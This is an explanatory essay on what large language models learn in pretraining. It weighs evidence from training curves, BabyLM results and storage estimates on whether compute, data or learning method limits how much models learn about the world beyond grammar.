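# Whether compute or data limits what AI models learn about the world beyond language

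## What pretraining teaches and what it would mean for compute or data to limit it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Most of the network's learning happens in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which it predicts the next piece of text over a very large corpus, mostly from the web. Developers then add shorter stages that turn the network into an assistant. Raschka explains in *What pretraining teaches* that these later stages mostly change how a model selects and presents abilities it already has, though they can also add some narrow knowledge or skills.

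Pretrained models can name capital cities, add numbers and keep track of who is in which room, although they are not explicitly trained to learn facts or to reason. Learning grammar appears to take only a small part of the training, and the rest seems to go into learning about the world the text describes. Researchers disagree about whether computing power, data or the way the networks learn limits what models learn about the world.

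### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a study of small open models, assumes 1.3 tokens per English word. The model uses the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters. The training program checks which token actually came next, then works backwards through the network, shifting each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

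The loss measures how badly the predictions went. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and the loss of the model is the average over many tokens:

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(token *t* | earlier tokens)

The loss is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats (about 1.44 bits each) if they are natural. A model's loss on a token is 1 bit if it gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 10 bits if it gave it a probability of one thousandth. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. In *Reading Without a Reader*, the perplexity of Pythia-160m, a 160-million-parameter model, starts near 63,000 and ends near 50. The starting value is no better than a blind guess over the whole vocabulary. In bits, the loss falls from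 about 16 per token to under 6.

Trott points out in *How a model got its weights* that each point on a loss curve averages the loss over thousands of examples, so the same smooth curve could come from abilities that improve together or arrive one after another.

The cost of training is its compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). For a standard network it is roughly

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

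*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the factor of 6. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Working backwards takes 2 more operations to calculate how the parameter should change and another 2 to pass the error down to the layer below, for a total of 6. This is consistent with a worked example in the European Commission's guidelines on AI models, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens.

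The rule leaves out attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens with the current one, but in a large model attention takes up most of the compute only for passages longer than about 64,000 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, so only the parameters used for that token count.

The number of training tokens is a factor in the formula for compute, so compute and data are not entirely separate limits. Training the same model on more text takes more compute, and extra compute can go into a larger model, new text, or repeated passes over the old text.

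### One objective, many lessons

Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, calls next-word prediction "massively multi-task learning" in the slides for *Intuitions on language models*. The examples below come from those slides, and two are shortened.

| Text so far | Right / wrong continuation | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| In my free time, I like to … | code / banana | Grammar |
| I went to the store to buy papaya, dragon fruit, and … | durian / squirrel | Word meaning |
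| The capital of Azerbaijan is … | Baku / London | A fact |
| 3 + 8 + 4 = … | 15 / 11 | Arithmetic |
| Zuko stands next to Iroh, who is making tea in the kitchen. Zuko leaves the … | kitchen / store | An inference about where someone is |

Among the wrong answers, "banana" is the wrong part of speech, while "London" is grammatical and names a capital but is false. "11" is the sum of only the first two numbers, so avoiding it takes more than a vague sense that small numbers follow small sums. The loss treats all of these mistakes in the same way, based on how much probability the right token failed to get, and nobody has to label what each sentence teaches.

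Real text is messier than the table. Wei goes through a Wikipedia sentence saying that Biden married Neilia Hunter, a student. He labels the surname world knowledge, the comma punctuation, and "a" grammar, and for "student" he writes "impossible?". Some tokens are impossible to predict, so part of the loss never goes away.

### Where language stops

The usual way to separate language from the rest of what a model learns comes from *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns, such as that English allows "blick" as a word but not "bnick", or that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, and it draws on four things that aren't specific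 to language: formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation as it unfolds, and social reasoning.

Research on the human brain motivates the distinction between language and other kinds of thinking. In scanners, the brain's language areas respond when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not during arithmetic, logic, music or the reading of computer code. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess, do sums and reason about cause and effect. This evidence from people does not settle whether an artificial network separates the two internally. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines that question.

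*Dancing with Deer* (2025) offers a test that is easier to apply, which is whether an ability carries over to another language. Formal competence differs between languages, but a bilingual person can use the same reasoning and social understanding in both. By this test, making "dogs" agree with "are" is specific to English, while adding 3 + 8 + 4 isn't tied to any particular language.

Knowing what a word means can involve both knowledge of how the word is used and knowledge of the world. A model could rank "durian" above "squirrel" because "durian" turns up in lists with "papaya", or because its parameters encode that durians are fruit and that shops sell fruit. Mahowald and colleagues class retrieving and combining word meanings as formal competence, since the brain's language areas respond to it. They class general conceptual knowledge as functional competence, since people also use it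 to understand pictures. A text-only model learns both from the same sentences, so they are much harder to separate in a model than in a person.

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) follows open models through saved snapshots of their training and finds that they master word forms and syntax before their representations of word meaning settle. The timing therefore doesn't group word meaning neatly with grammar either. Someone who counts word meaning as language will attribute a larger share of what models learn to language than someone who counts only grammar.

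Mahowald and colleagues, writing about models up to GPT-4, judged formal competence in English to be near human level and functional competence to be patchy. The second judgment is now more out of date than the first, but the distinction between the two kinds of competence does not depend on it.

### An early statement of the claim

The claim at issue is that a model learns grammar early and that most of the training effort then goes into learning facts, models of how the world works, and skills. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives an influential early version of this claim. It describes what a network learns as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls.

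A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and the space occur lowers it to about 5. Learning spelling, punctuation and plurals lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words (after "Jefferson", "Washington" becomes more likely) lowers it to just under 3. At about 2 bits the model's sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 its text sounds human for a few sentences at a time. Gwern estimates that people have a loss of about 0.7 bits.

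Each stage of learning removes less error than the one before and takes longer. A model that always matches "he" and "she" to the right name beats one that guesses at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, because the difference is a single letter in a long stretch of text. Keeping track over ten sentences of whether a character is alive reduces error by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Yet fixing these errors requires some grasp of causes, people and objects, which is why Gwern says "the last bits are deepest".

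This is a reconstruction with round numbers, not the log of one training run, and Gwern himself raised doubts about it. There might not be enough text in existence for such faint signals to register, models might be far too small, the network design might be wrong, or models might keep absorbing literal facts forever without learning to reason. The first three doubts correspond roughly to the candidate limits of data, compute and method.

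In a later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern notes that even a small, old model such as GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, though it does far worse than people on benchmarks and real tasks. If that is right, human-level average prediction error does not indicate human-level understanding, which depends instead on which tokens a model gets right. He suspects that people do better on the important ones.

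### Four ways to count effort

"Most of the effort" can mean at least four things, and they don't agree.

One can count the tokens a model reads before an ability becomes stable. By this measure, grammar seems to need relatively little text. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), the open model OLMo 2 passed 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to score steadily above chance on questions about other people's false beliefs. However, the count shows only when each ability became stable, not which text taught it, because a sentence about Azerbaijan read late in training still teaches grammar as well as facts.

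Within a single training run, counting compute gives the same shares as counting tokens, because every token takes the same 6 operations per parameter. The two counts give different shares when comparing models, because a larger model uses more compute on each token and needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

One can count the bits stored in a model's parameters. A rule of grammar is short and covers any number of sentences, while a list of capitals has to be stored item by item. Wei guesses that a small model has room for only the facts most worth memorising, and that a large one can store the rare ones as well. Gwern remarks that a network could probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition takes up, and that it learns the procedure only because no table could hold all the arithmetic on the internet. So a model may need a great deal of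 text to learn a skill, even if the skill takes up very little space in its parameters.

Finally, one can measure learning by how much loss it removes, which leads to the opposite conclusion. By Gwern's figures, the fall from 8 bits to 2 covers about four fifths of the distance between random guessing and a human reader, and nearly all of that fall comes from learning letters, spelling and word association. Wei makes a similar point with invented weights. If grammar counts for a thousandth of overall accuracy and spatial reasoning for a millionth, a model could go from hopeless to perfect at spatial reasoning with no visible change in overall accuracy.

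The claim that most pretraining effort goes into learning about the world rather than language is therefore plausible if effort is measured in tokens or compute, likely true if it is measured in stored bits, and wrong if it is measured by how much the loss falls.

### What it means for an input to be the limit

A bottleneck is the input whose increase, with the others held fixed, would improve the result most. Comparing inputs requires a common step, such as doubling each in turn. A developer who doubles only the compute can train a bigger model or make more passes over the same text. A developer who doubles only the text can repeat it less, or train a smaller model on more of it. The bottleneck is the input that lowers the loss more when doubled, and it can change as the quantities grow. It can also depend on which result is measured, since the input that most improves the average loss may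 not be the one that most improves arithmetic.

"Data" can also mean either the amount of text or its content. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6% on one narrow grammatical pattern, which is about chance. A model with 124 million parameters scored 78.9% after training on 100 million tokens to which the researchers had made a tiny targeted change. For that pattern, training on the right sentences produced a better score than using vastly more compute and text.

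The third candidate is the learning method, meaning the architecture, the objective and the procedure that updates the parameters. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while a leading model takes in tens to hundreds of trillions. Larger models learn more from each token, but he reads the published scaling results as showing that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss. He concludes that people learn on a different curve. In linguistics, Wilcox et al. (2025) also argue for models that can learn from human-scale data.

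*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. People bring years of experience to a new task. In an experiment the essay cites, human players finished a simple platform game in under 2 minutes, but took over 20 when researchers masked its familiar visual cues. The essay also argues that most known ways of getting more out of each example require extra computation per example. If that holds, a better method would partly be a way of using more compute to make up for scarce data, and the three candidates would be less independent than the definition suggests.

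### Beyond grammar and beyond text

"The world beyond language" covers two kinds of knowledge that may have different bottlenecks. One kind is written out in text. For example, the fact that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan goes beyond grammar, but it appears on many web pages. Mahowald and colleagues stress how much everyday and scientific knowledge people pass on through language, which is why a model can learn it from language.

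Other knowledge, such as how firmly to grip an egg or how a car feels when it starts to slide, is rarely written down. Dwarkesh observes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not yet produced robots that handle complex, open-ended tasks. *Dancing with Deer* puts in the same category the social understanding that comes from a lifetime of using language in physical and social settings.

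The border is not sharp. Gwern points out that language models encode a surprising amount of visual knowledge, and that robotics has gained a lot from models that learned from text. Still, it makes sense to ask how often a fact like the one about Baku appears in the corpus and whether the model has room for it. Doubling the web text would probably do very little to teach a model how to grip the egg, and the data in short supply for that are video, touch and records of action.

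## The order in which models learn grammar, facts and skills

To find out when models learn something, researchers either train separate models on corpora of different sizes and compare them, or test copies of one model saved during training. With both methods, they find that models learn common grammatical patterns early, and common sense and multi-step reasoning much later. But these stages overlap considerably, and some grammar is among the last things a model learns.

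### Models trained on 1 million to 30 billion words

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Three versions were trained at each corpus size of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, using text from Wikipedia and Smashwords, a site for self-published books. The standard RoBERTa had trained on about 30 billion words, which also included news and web pages. Networks with random parameters showed what result each probe would give before a model had learned anything.

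Classifier probing tests whether the numbers inside a network contain information about grammar and meaning. The researchers froze the model and trained a small separate classifier on the numbers it computed for the words of a sentence. The classifier had to work out something about the sentence, such as which word is a verb or who did what to whom. If the classifier does better with a trained model's numbers than with a random network's, the difference must come from what the model learned. Nine of the ten tasks concerned syntax or meaning. In the tenth, the Winograd task, the classifier had to identify what a pronoun refers to when only common sense can decide. For example, in "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", grammar allows "it" to be either object.

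A powerful classifier might solve much of a task by itself. Description-length probing allows for this by counting the bits needed to send someone the right answers, if that person already has the model's internal numbers:

description length = bits for the classifier + bits for the answers, given the classifier

To estimate the total description length, the researchers trained a classifier on 0.1% of the examples, counted the bits it needed to encode the next portion, added that portion to the training set, and repeated this through 11 portions. A shorter description means the information is easier to extract.

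BLiMP tests grammar without a classifier, using 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs that cover 12 grammatical phenomena. The sentences in a pair differ by a single edit that makes one of them unacceptable. A model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

SuperGLUE measures practical language understanding, and models get some extra training on each task before being tested. The researchers used five of its tasks, including answering yes/no questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event. The published version (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2021) added a test of factual knowledge in which a model completes statements without extra training.

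The gains came at very different points:

| Ability | Amount of training text |
|---|---|
| Agreement, as in "the dogs are" (BLiMP) | Nearly all gains between 1 million and 10 million words |
| Syntax (classifier probing) | 90% of gains by about 10 million words |
| All ten classifier tasks together | 90% of gains by under 20 million words |
| Questions and other long-distance dependencies (BLiMP) | 90% of gains between 1 million and 100 million words |
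| Winograd commonsense task | Clear rise only between 1 billion and 30 billion words |
| SuperGLUE | Fastest gains on most tasks above 1 billion words, and most still rising at 30 billion |
| Quantifiers (BLiMP) | Never learned effectively |

Description-length probing gave similar results to the classifiers, with most of the improvement on grammar and meaning coming before 100 million words of training text. Models trained on 100 million words came within 9 points of the human score on BLiMP as a whole, and training on 300 times as much text raised the score by only 6 points.

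Zhang and colleagues concluded that something other than the grammar and meaning they had tested must drive the later gains on SuperGLUE. Their leading candidate was common sense, though the published version calls the missing forms of knowledge "unidentified". They also suggested that a model may encode a grammatical feature long before using it. In an earlier experiment on the same models, Warstadt and others had found that RoBERTa could extract many grammatical features after little training, but needed orders of magnitude more text before it relied on them when generalising to new cases. Some of the late improvement may therefore still be linguistic.

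The 90% figures compare models with each other and don't measure how much of English syntax a model has learned. The researchers rescaled each classifier task so that the worst model scored 0 and the best, usually the standard RoBERTa, scored 1. A model with 90% of the gains in syntax has therefore gone 90% of the way from the worst model's score to the best model's score.

The evidence on common sense is weaker than the evidence on grammar. It comes mainly from the Winograd task, which is known to be noisy, and the researchers couldn't fit a learning curve to that task in the description-length test. The Winograd score also rises at the model trained on 30 billion words, where the comparison is least clean because that model was trained on different kinds of text as well as more of it.

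Training on more text usually takes more compute. Raffel and others, whose results Zhang and colleagues discuss, separated the two by having every model process 34 billion tokens in total. Models trained repeatedly on about 500 million words did about as well on practical tasks as models trained on 34 billion words. Raffel and others used a different architecture, T5, so the two studies aren't exactly comparable. But if the result also holds for RoBERTa, part of the apparent need for billions of words is a need for more training on the words a model already has.

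### The BabyLM competitions

Since 2023, a yearly competition called BabyLM has tested how much a model can learn from a small corpus. Entrants train on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another, roughly the range that children hear. But only 39% of the first official corpora was plausible input for a child, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia.

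*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best BLiMP scores for such models come from GPT-BERT, which won the BabyLM challenge in 2024. GPT-BERT trains on both next-word and missing-word prediction, and scored 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. This gain of 5 points from ten times as much text fits the early flattening in the RoBERTa curves. Individual people score close to 90%, and the majority answer of a group scores 96%.

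The third round, in 2025, gives a sharper contrast between grammar and world knowledge than the Winograd task does. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters. The entries stayed near chance on EWoK, a test of elementary world knowledge that changes the context of a sentence and checks whether the model's probabilities change as common sense requires. The corpus is full of everyday conversation, children's stories and film subtitles, so a lack of everyday subject matter probably doesn't fully explain the low EWoK scores.

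The fourth round is still open, and its workshop is due in late October 2026. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track as of 8 September, with two of their own at the top. The ten scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP. On GlobalPIQA, which tests knowledge of everyday physical actions and the uses of objects, they scored between 36% and 41%, while guessing would score 37.5%. The organisers announced GlobalPIQA only shortly before the deadline (*Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, 2026), so teams had little chance to tune their models for it.

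These BLiMP scores are well below GPT-BERT's 81% with the same number of words. One possible reason is that the organisers set no limit on repeating the corpus until 2025, when they capped the total text a model could train on at ten times the corpus size. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the cap. More compute was associated with higher scores in the 2024 round, which favoured well-funded teams, and children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times. The cap may not explain the whole gap, because the 2026 table ranks models by their average on nine measures, only one of which is BLiMP.

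Models also learn grammar early in languages other than English. By May 2026, the best scores on the leaderboard's equivalents of BLiMP were 81.7% for Dutch and 78.6% for Chinese, each after training on 50 million words, compared with 80.75% for English after about 100 million. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports these figures, as well as a score of 86% on a Quebec French test for a model with 125 million parameters. The tests contain different sentences, so the small differences between languages mean little.

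With the corpus fixed, entrants have gained most from changing the method, and in 2025 the best results came from new training objectives and architectures. The most popular idea is to train the model on easier text before harder text, but this has not brought consistent gains when people choose the order. After the organisers limited how often models could repeat the training text, Charpentier and colleagues no longer found a strong link between compute and scores in the text-only tracks. At this very small scale, method seems to matter more than extra compute.

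### Grammar that comes late

Average BLiMP scores hide large differences between constructions. Agreement between a subject and its verb is frequent, and the two words are usually close together. In "What did the guest say the cook had burnt?", "what" is the object of "burnt", at the other end of the sentence. Models see far fewer sentences like this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both distance and rarity delay learning.

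Quantifiers were harder still. English speakers accept "Nobody ate more than two cookies" but not "Nobody ate at least two cookies". Even the RoBERTa model trained on 30 billion words did not reliably learn such contrasts, which may depend on subtle knowledge of how people use language as well as on syntax.

Small models do worse when a test concentrates on rare constructions. On PoSH-Bench, a set of sentence pairs built around the constructions that linguists argue about most, GPT-2 scored 65% after training on 10 million words. It scored barely above chance on forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Bazin and colleagues report the same pattern in other studies. More text, up to 100 million words, mostly improves scores slightly on constructions a model already handles well and does little for those it fails on.

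A model can also score well on sentence pairs by using word statistics instead of grammar. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tested 14 models on words like "any" and "ever", which need a negation or something similar nearby. Across languages and model sizes, the best predictor of a model's score was how well the same pairs could be solved from short runs of adjacent words. A model that has learned which words tend to occur side by side will get many such pairs right without any rule that would work in an unfamiliar sentence. Some early BLiMP gains may therefore reflect word statistics. Even enormous amounts of text don't guarantee complete grammar, since Llama-3 70B scored at chance on one narrow pattern.

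### The Implicit Curriculum

Larger models need a different kind of test because training dozens of them on corpora of different sizes is impractical. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested saved copies of each model roughly every 20 billion tokens, up to the first trillion tokens of training.

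Under the Implicit Curriculum hypothesis, models pick up skills in a stable order, with simple skills coming before the combinations built from them. The researchers who proposed it wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. The simple tasks include copying a string, turning "child" into "children", translating "hello" into French, naming a country's capital, and doing arithmetic in two or three steps. Most composite tasks chain simple ones together. For instance, the model must turn "run" into "running" and write it in capitals, or translate "hola" into English and spell the result backwards.

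A task "emerges" in a model at the first saved copy whose accuracy on it exceeds a fixed threshold, 80% for the main result. The researchers ranked the tasks by when they emerged in each model and compared the rankings for all 45 pairs of models. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order in both models, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlations ran from .64 to .93, with an average of .81. Even Amber and Crystal, two same-size models trained on very different mixtures of ordinary text and code, had a correlation of .87.

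Models learned copying and simple pronoun resolution first, then changing letters to upper or lower case, then plurals and "-ing" forms, then tasks that depend on knowledge, such as translation. They learned multi-step arithmetic and other complex tasks last. This order roughly fits one theory of scaling, which proposes that training first picks up the patterns that remove the most error. The order was not grammar, then facts, then skills, since copying is a skill and came before everything else, while multi-step arithmetic came after naming capitals.

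The evidence on composite tasks is more mixed, as models sometimes learn a composite before at least one of its components. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either component, as the hypothesis predicts. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3 it emerged before both. All three involve picking out a first letter. The stand-alone version of that task uses a whole phrase, while the composite versions use a single word, which may explain why the supposedly simpler task came later.

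Liu and colleagues also represented each task by averaging a model's internal activations over the prompts it answered correctly. They then predicted the learning curve of a composite task from the curves of tasks with similar representations, without using any of the composite task's own scores. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When the researchers used only simple tasks, the average error rose in every model, so knowing when a model learns the parts is not quite enough to predict when it will learn to combine them.

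How stable the order is across models depends heavily on the definition of emergence. If a task counts as learned once a model reaches a given fraction of its own best score, the average correlation between models' orders falls to about .5, and for some pairs it is close to zero. Liu and colleagues reply that a weak model can come close to its own best score and still be unable to do the task. This is a fair objection to the relative measure, but it also means that the models share the order in which they become able to do tasks, not necessarily the order in which they finish learning them.

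The study can't show when these models learned basic grammar. Its prompts give a few worked examples followed by a new case, so the model must already be able to learn from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues found no robust sign of this ability in BabyLM-sized models, and they cite earlier work showing that the attention mechanisms behind it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The RoBERTa results suggest that models have largely learned common grammar by then. The world-knowledge category also has only two tasks, one on capitals and one on currencies, which are both well documented. Models could easily learn rarer facts much later.

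### How small a share of training grammar needs

If 100 million words are enough for most common grammar, the share of a modern training run looks tiny. At 1.3 tokens per word, they make 130 million tokens. For a run of 15 trillion tokens, the scale of Llama-3 70B, the calculation is

130 million / 15 trillion ≈ 0.0009%

or about 0.001%. The remaining 99.999% would then be available for everything else. Taken literally, this overstates the case.

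Small models train on their corpus many times, while a large run repeats most of its text far less, so the total number of tokens processed is a better comparison than corpus size. Ten passes over 100 million words, the current BabyLM limit, come to 1.3 billion tokens, or about 0.009% of a large run of 15 trillion. A hundred passes would come to 0.09%. OLMo 2 passed 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens, which would be 0.17% of the large run. That figure is an upper limit, since the model may have reached 80% earlier.

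| Basis for the estimate | Tokens processed | Share of 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million words, read once | 130 million | 0.0009% |
| 100 million words, read ten times | 1.3 billion | 0.009% |
| OLMo 2 passing 80% on a grammar test | at most 25 billion | at most 0.17% |
| 30 billion words, read once | 39 billion | 0.26% |

These estimates differ by a factor of up to 300, but all are well below 1%. It seems safe to say that a model trained on trillions of tokens learns most of its common grammar in a very small part of the run. An exact figure such as 0.001% is unreliable because it depends on the test, the pass mark and the number of repetitions.

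Grammar keeps improving slowly for a long time, so even a reliable figure would not show that the rest of the run goes into learning about the world. Between 100 million and 30 billion words of training text, the RoBERTa models gained 6 points on BLiMP while their Winograd and SuperGLUE scores also rose. Some of the remaining grammar is rare, so a model may need a lot of text to see enough examples of it.

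Models also start learning about the world before they finish learning grammar. In the classifier tests, the curve for meaning rose only slightly later than the one for syntax and was still rising a little after 100 million words. During training, BabyLM models generally improved on both BLiMP, which tests grammar, and EWoK, which tests world knowledge, though the EWoK gains were very small. A model can learn both from the same sentence, but word order recurs in almost every sentence, while any particular fact appears much less often.

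## How much storage and how many repetitions facts need

A model may learn grammar early because grammar takes little storage, because it recurs in almost every sentence, or for both reasons. Researchers have estimated how much storage language and facts need, and how many times a fact must appear in training before a model stores it. They found that facts need a lot of storage and many repetitions.

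### The size of English in bits

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimate in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* that an adult speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about English, or roughly 1.5 megabytes. This is a Fermi estimate, meant to be accurate only to the right order of magnitude. For each part of the language, they compared a learner's uncertainty before and after learning. For example, someone who starts with eight equally likely possibilities and learns which one is right has gained 3 bits.

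| Part of the language | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 375–1,500 |
| Forms of words | 400,000 | 200,000–640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 | 554,000–40,000,000 |
| How common words are | 80,000 | 40,000–120,000 |
| Syntax | 697 | 134–1,394 |
| Total | 12.5 million | 0.8–41 million |

Word meaning makes up 96% of the total and syntax less than 0.01%.

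For word meaning, Mollica and Piantadosi pictured a space of all possible meanings in which each word covers a small region. Someone who hears "accordion" for the first time could be anywhere in the space. Someone who knows the word is down to one small region, even if they are unsure whether it includes concertinas. Distances between nouns in WordNet, a database of word relations, suggested that this narrowing is worth 0.5 to 2 bits per dimension, and earlier studies had put the number of dimensions at 100 to 500. The best guess assumes 40,000 words and idioms:

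40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit = 12 million bits

The lower bound comes from a different argument, which assumes that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to work out which word goes with which. Learning the correct pairings would still take about 554,000 bits, nearly 800 times the estimate for syntax.

The syntax figure comes from counting the ways to bracket a sentence. Three words can be grouped in two ways, so identifying the right one takes 1 bit. Eleven words can be grouped in 16,796 ways, which takes 14 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences chosen to illustrate different constructions. The method is crude, because brackets don't show which noun is the subject and English has many exceptions that 111 sentences can't cover. Even if syntax took a thousand times as much information, it would be only about 5% of the total.

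### Bits of fact per parameter

Converting these bits into parameters requires a measure of how much a network can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got one by inventing people. Each person had a name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work. A computer picked most of these attributes at random, so the researchers knew exactly how much information a biography contained. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, and the employer determined the place of work:

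log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits per person

Names add a few more bits. The researchers used varied templates to turn the attributes into English sentences, and trained GPT-2-based networks from scratch on only these biographies.

To find out how much a network had stored, they added up its loss on the tokens that carried facts and ignored the loss on the wording around them:

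bits stored = bits in the facts − bits of loss remaining on the facts

A birth city, for example, contains log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information. If the network gives the right city a probability of one half, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so it has stored about 6.6 bits.

With enough training, networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. A network's shape, whether deep and narrow or shallow and wide, made little difference. The networks could also use these facts to answer questions. After training on questions about half of the people, a network could answer similar questions about the other half. Only networks filled to the limit lost accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2.

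Reducing each parameter from 16 bits to 8 after training barely affected the network's capacity for facts, so the facts took up about a quarter of the remaining memory, but reducing it to 4 bits cut capacity by more than half. A mixture-of-experts network with 32 experts stored about three quarters as much per parameter as a standard network, though it used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token. Since compute depends on the parameters in use and storage on nearly all of them, a developer can add room for facts with less extra compute than a standard network would need.

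Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used a different definition of storage and got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small networks on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. Because the sequences contain no patterns, a network can only memorise them. They calculated how many bits it would take to write down the whole dataset, and subtracted the number needed by someone who already had the network. They then enlarged the dataset until the difference stopped growing. The average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit, so doubling the physical memory raised capacity by only 9%.

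The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues counted every memorised bit, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts. A network trained on biographies must also store sentence patterns and make each fact retrievable from a name. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a still lower figure, about 0.8 bits per parameter, for small networks that memorised random labels. Bits per parameter therefore depend on the task and the way of counting, but within each set-up storage grows roughly in line with parameters. Because of this relationship, researchers can try to guess the size of a closed model from the obscure facts it recalls.

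When Morris and colleagues switched from random sequences to real text, their networks memorised individual passages until they ran out of room. With still more text, they memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting new ones. The researchers suggest that a network without room for every passage has to save space by sharing information between them. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes, but the 15 trillion tokens it was trained on take up around 7 terabytes, about 2,000 times as much.

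### English in 6 million parameters

At 2 bits per parameter, the 12.5 million bits of English would fit into

12.5 million / 2 ≈ 6.2 million parameters

That is 0.09% of a model with 7 billion parameters. Syntax alone would need about 350 parameters. The share rises to 0.6% if we use Mollica and Piantadosi's upper bound for English and assume only 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the 14 billion bits such a model could hold exceed all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

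There are real models of about this size. For *TinyStories* (2023), Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical 3- or 4-year-old would understand. To keep the stories varied, they required each one to include a verb, a noun and an adjective picked at random from about 1,500 basic words. They trained small networks on the stories, gave the networks the openings of about 50 new stories to finish, and had GPT-4 mark the results out of 10. The TinyStories models in this table all have eight layers.

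| Model | Grammar | Consistency with the opening |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 1 million parameters | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| TinyStories, 2.5 million | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| TinyStories, 8.3 million | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| TinyStories, 28 million | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| GPT-2 large, 774 million | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 9.9 |

A network with a few million parameters can therefore write mostly grammatical English. The grammar score also flattened out before the other scores during training. Everyday facts required a larger model. The model with 1 million parameters failed every question about them, while one with 33 million got most of them right. Eldan and Li found that factual knowledge depended more on the width of the network, while keeping track of the story depended more on the number of layers. A model with a single layer knew some facts but failed every test of consistency.

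This only loosely supports the figure of 6 million, because the stories use a small part of English. Mollica and Piantadosi's total is about 312 bits per word, so 1,500 words would need only 470,000 bits, or 235,000 parameters. The model that wrote reasonably consistent stories was about 35 times larger. It must have used some of the extra parameters to represent the children's world and follow a plot, but it may also have needed some because networks store language less compactly than the calculation assumes. If all of English also needed 35 times as many parameters as calculated, it would take up around 220 million, or 3% of a 7-billion-parameter model.

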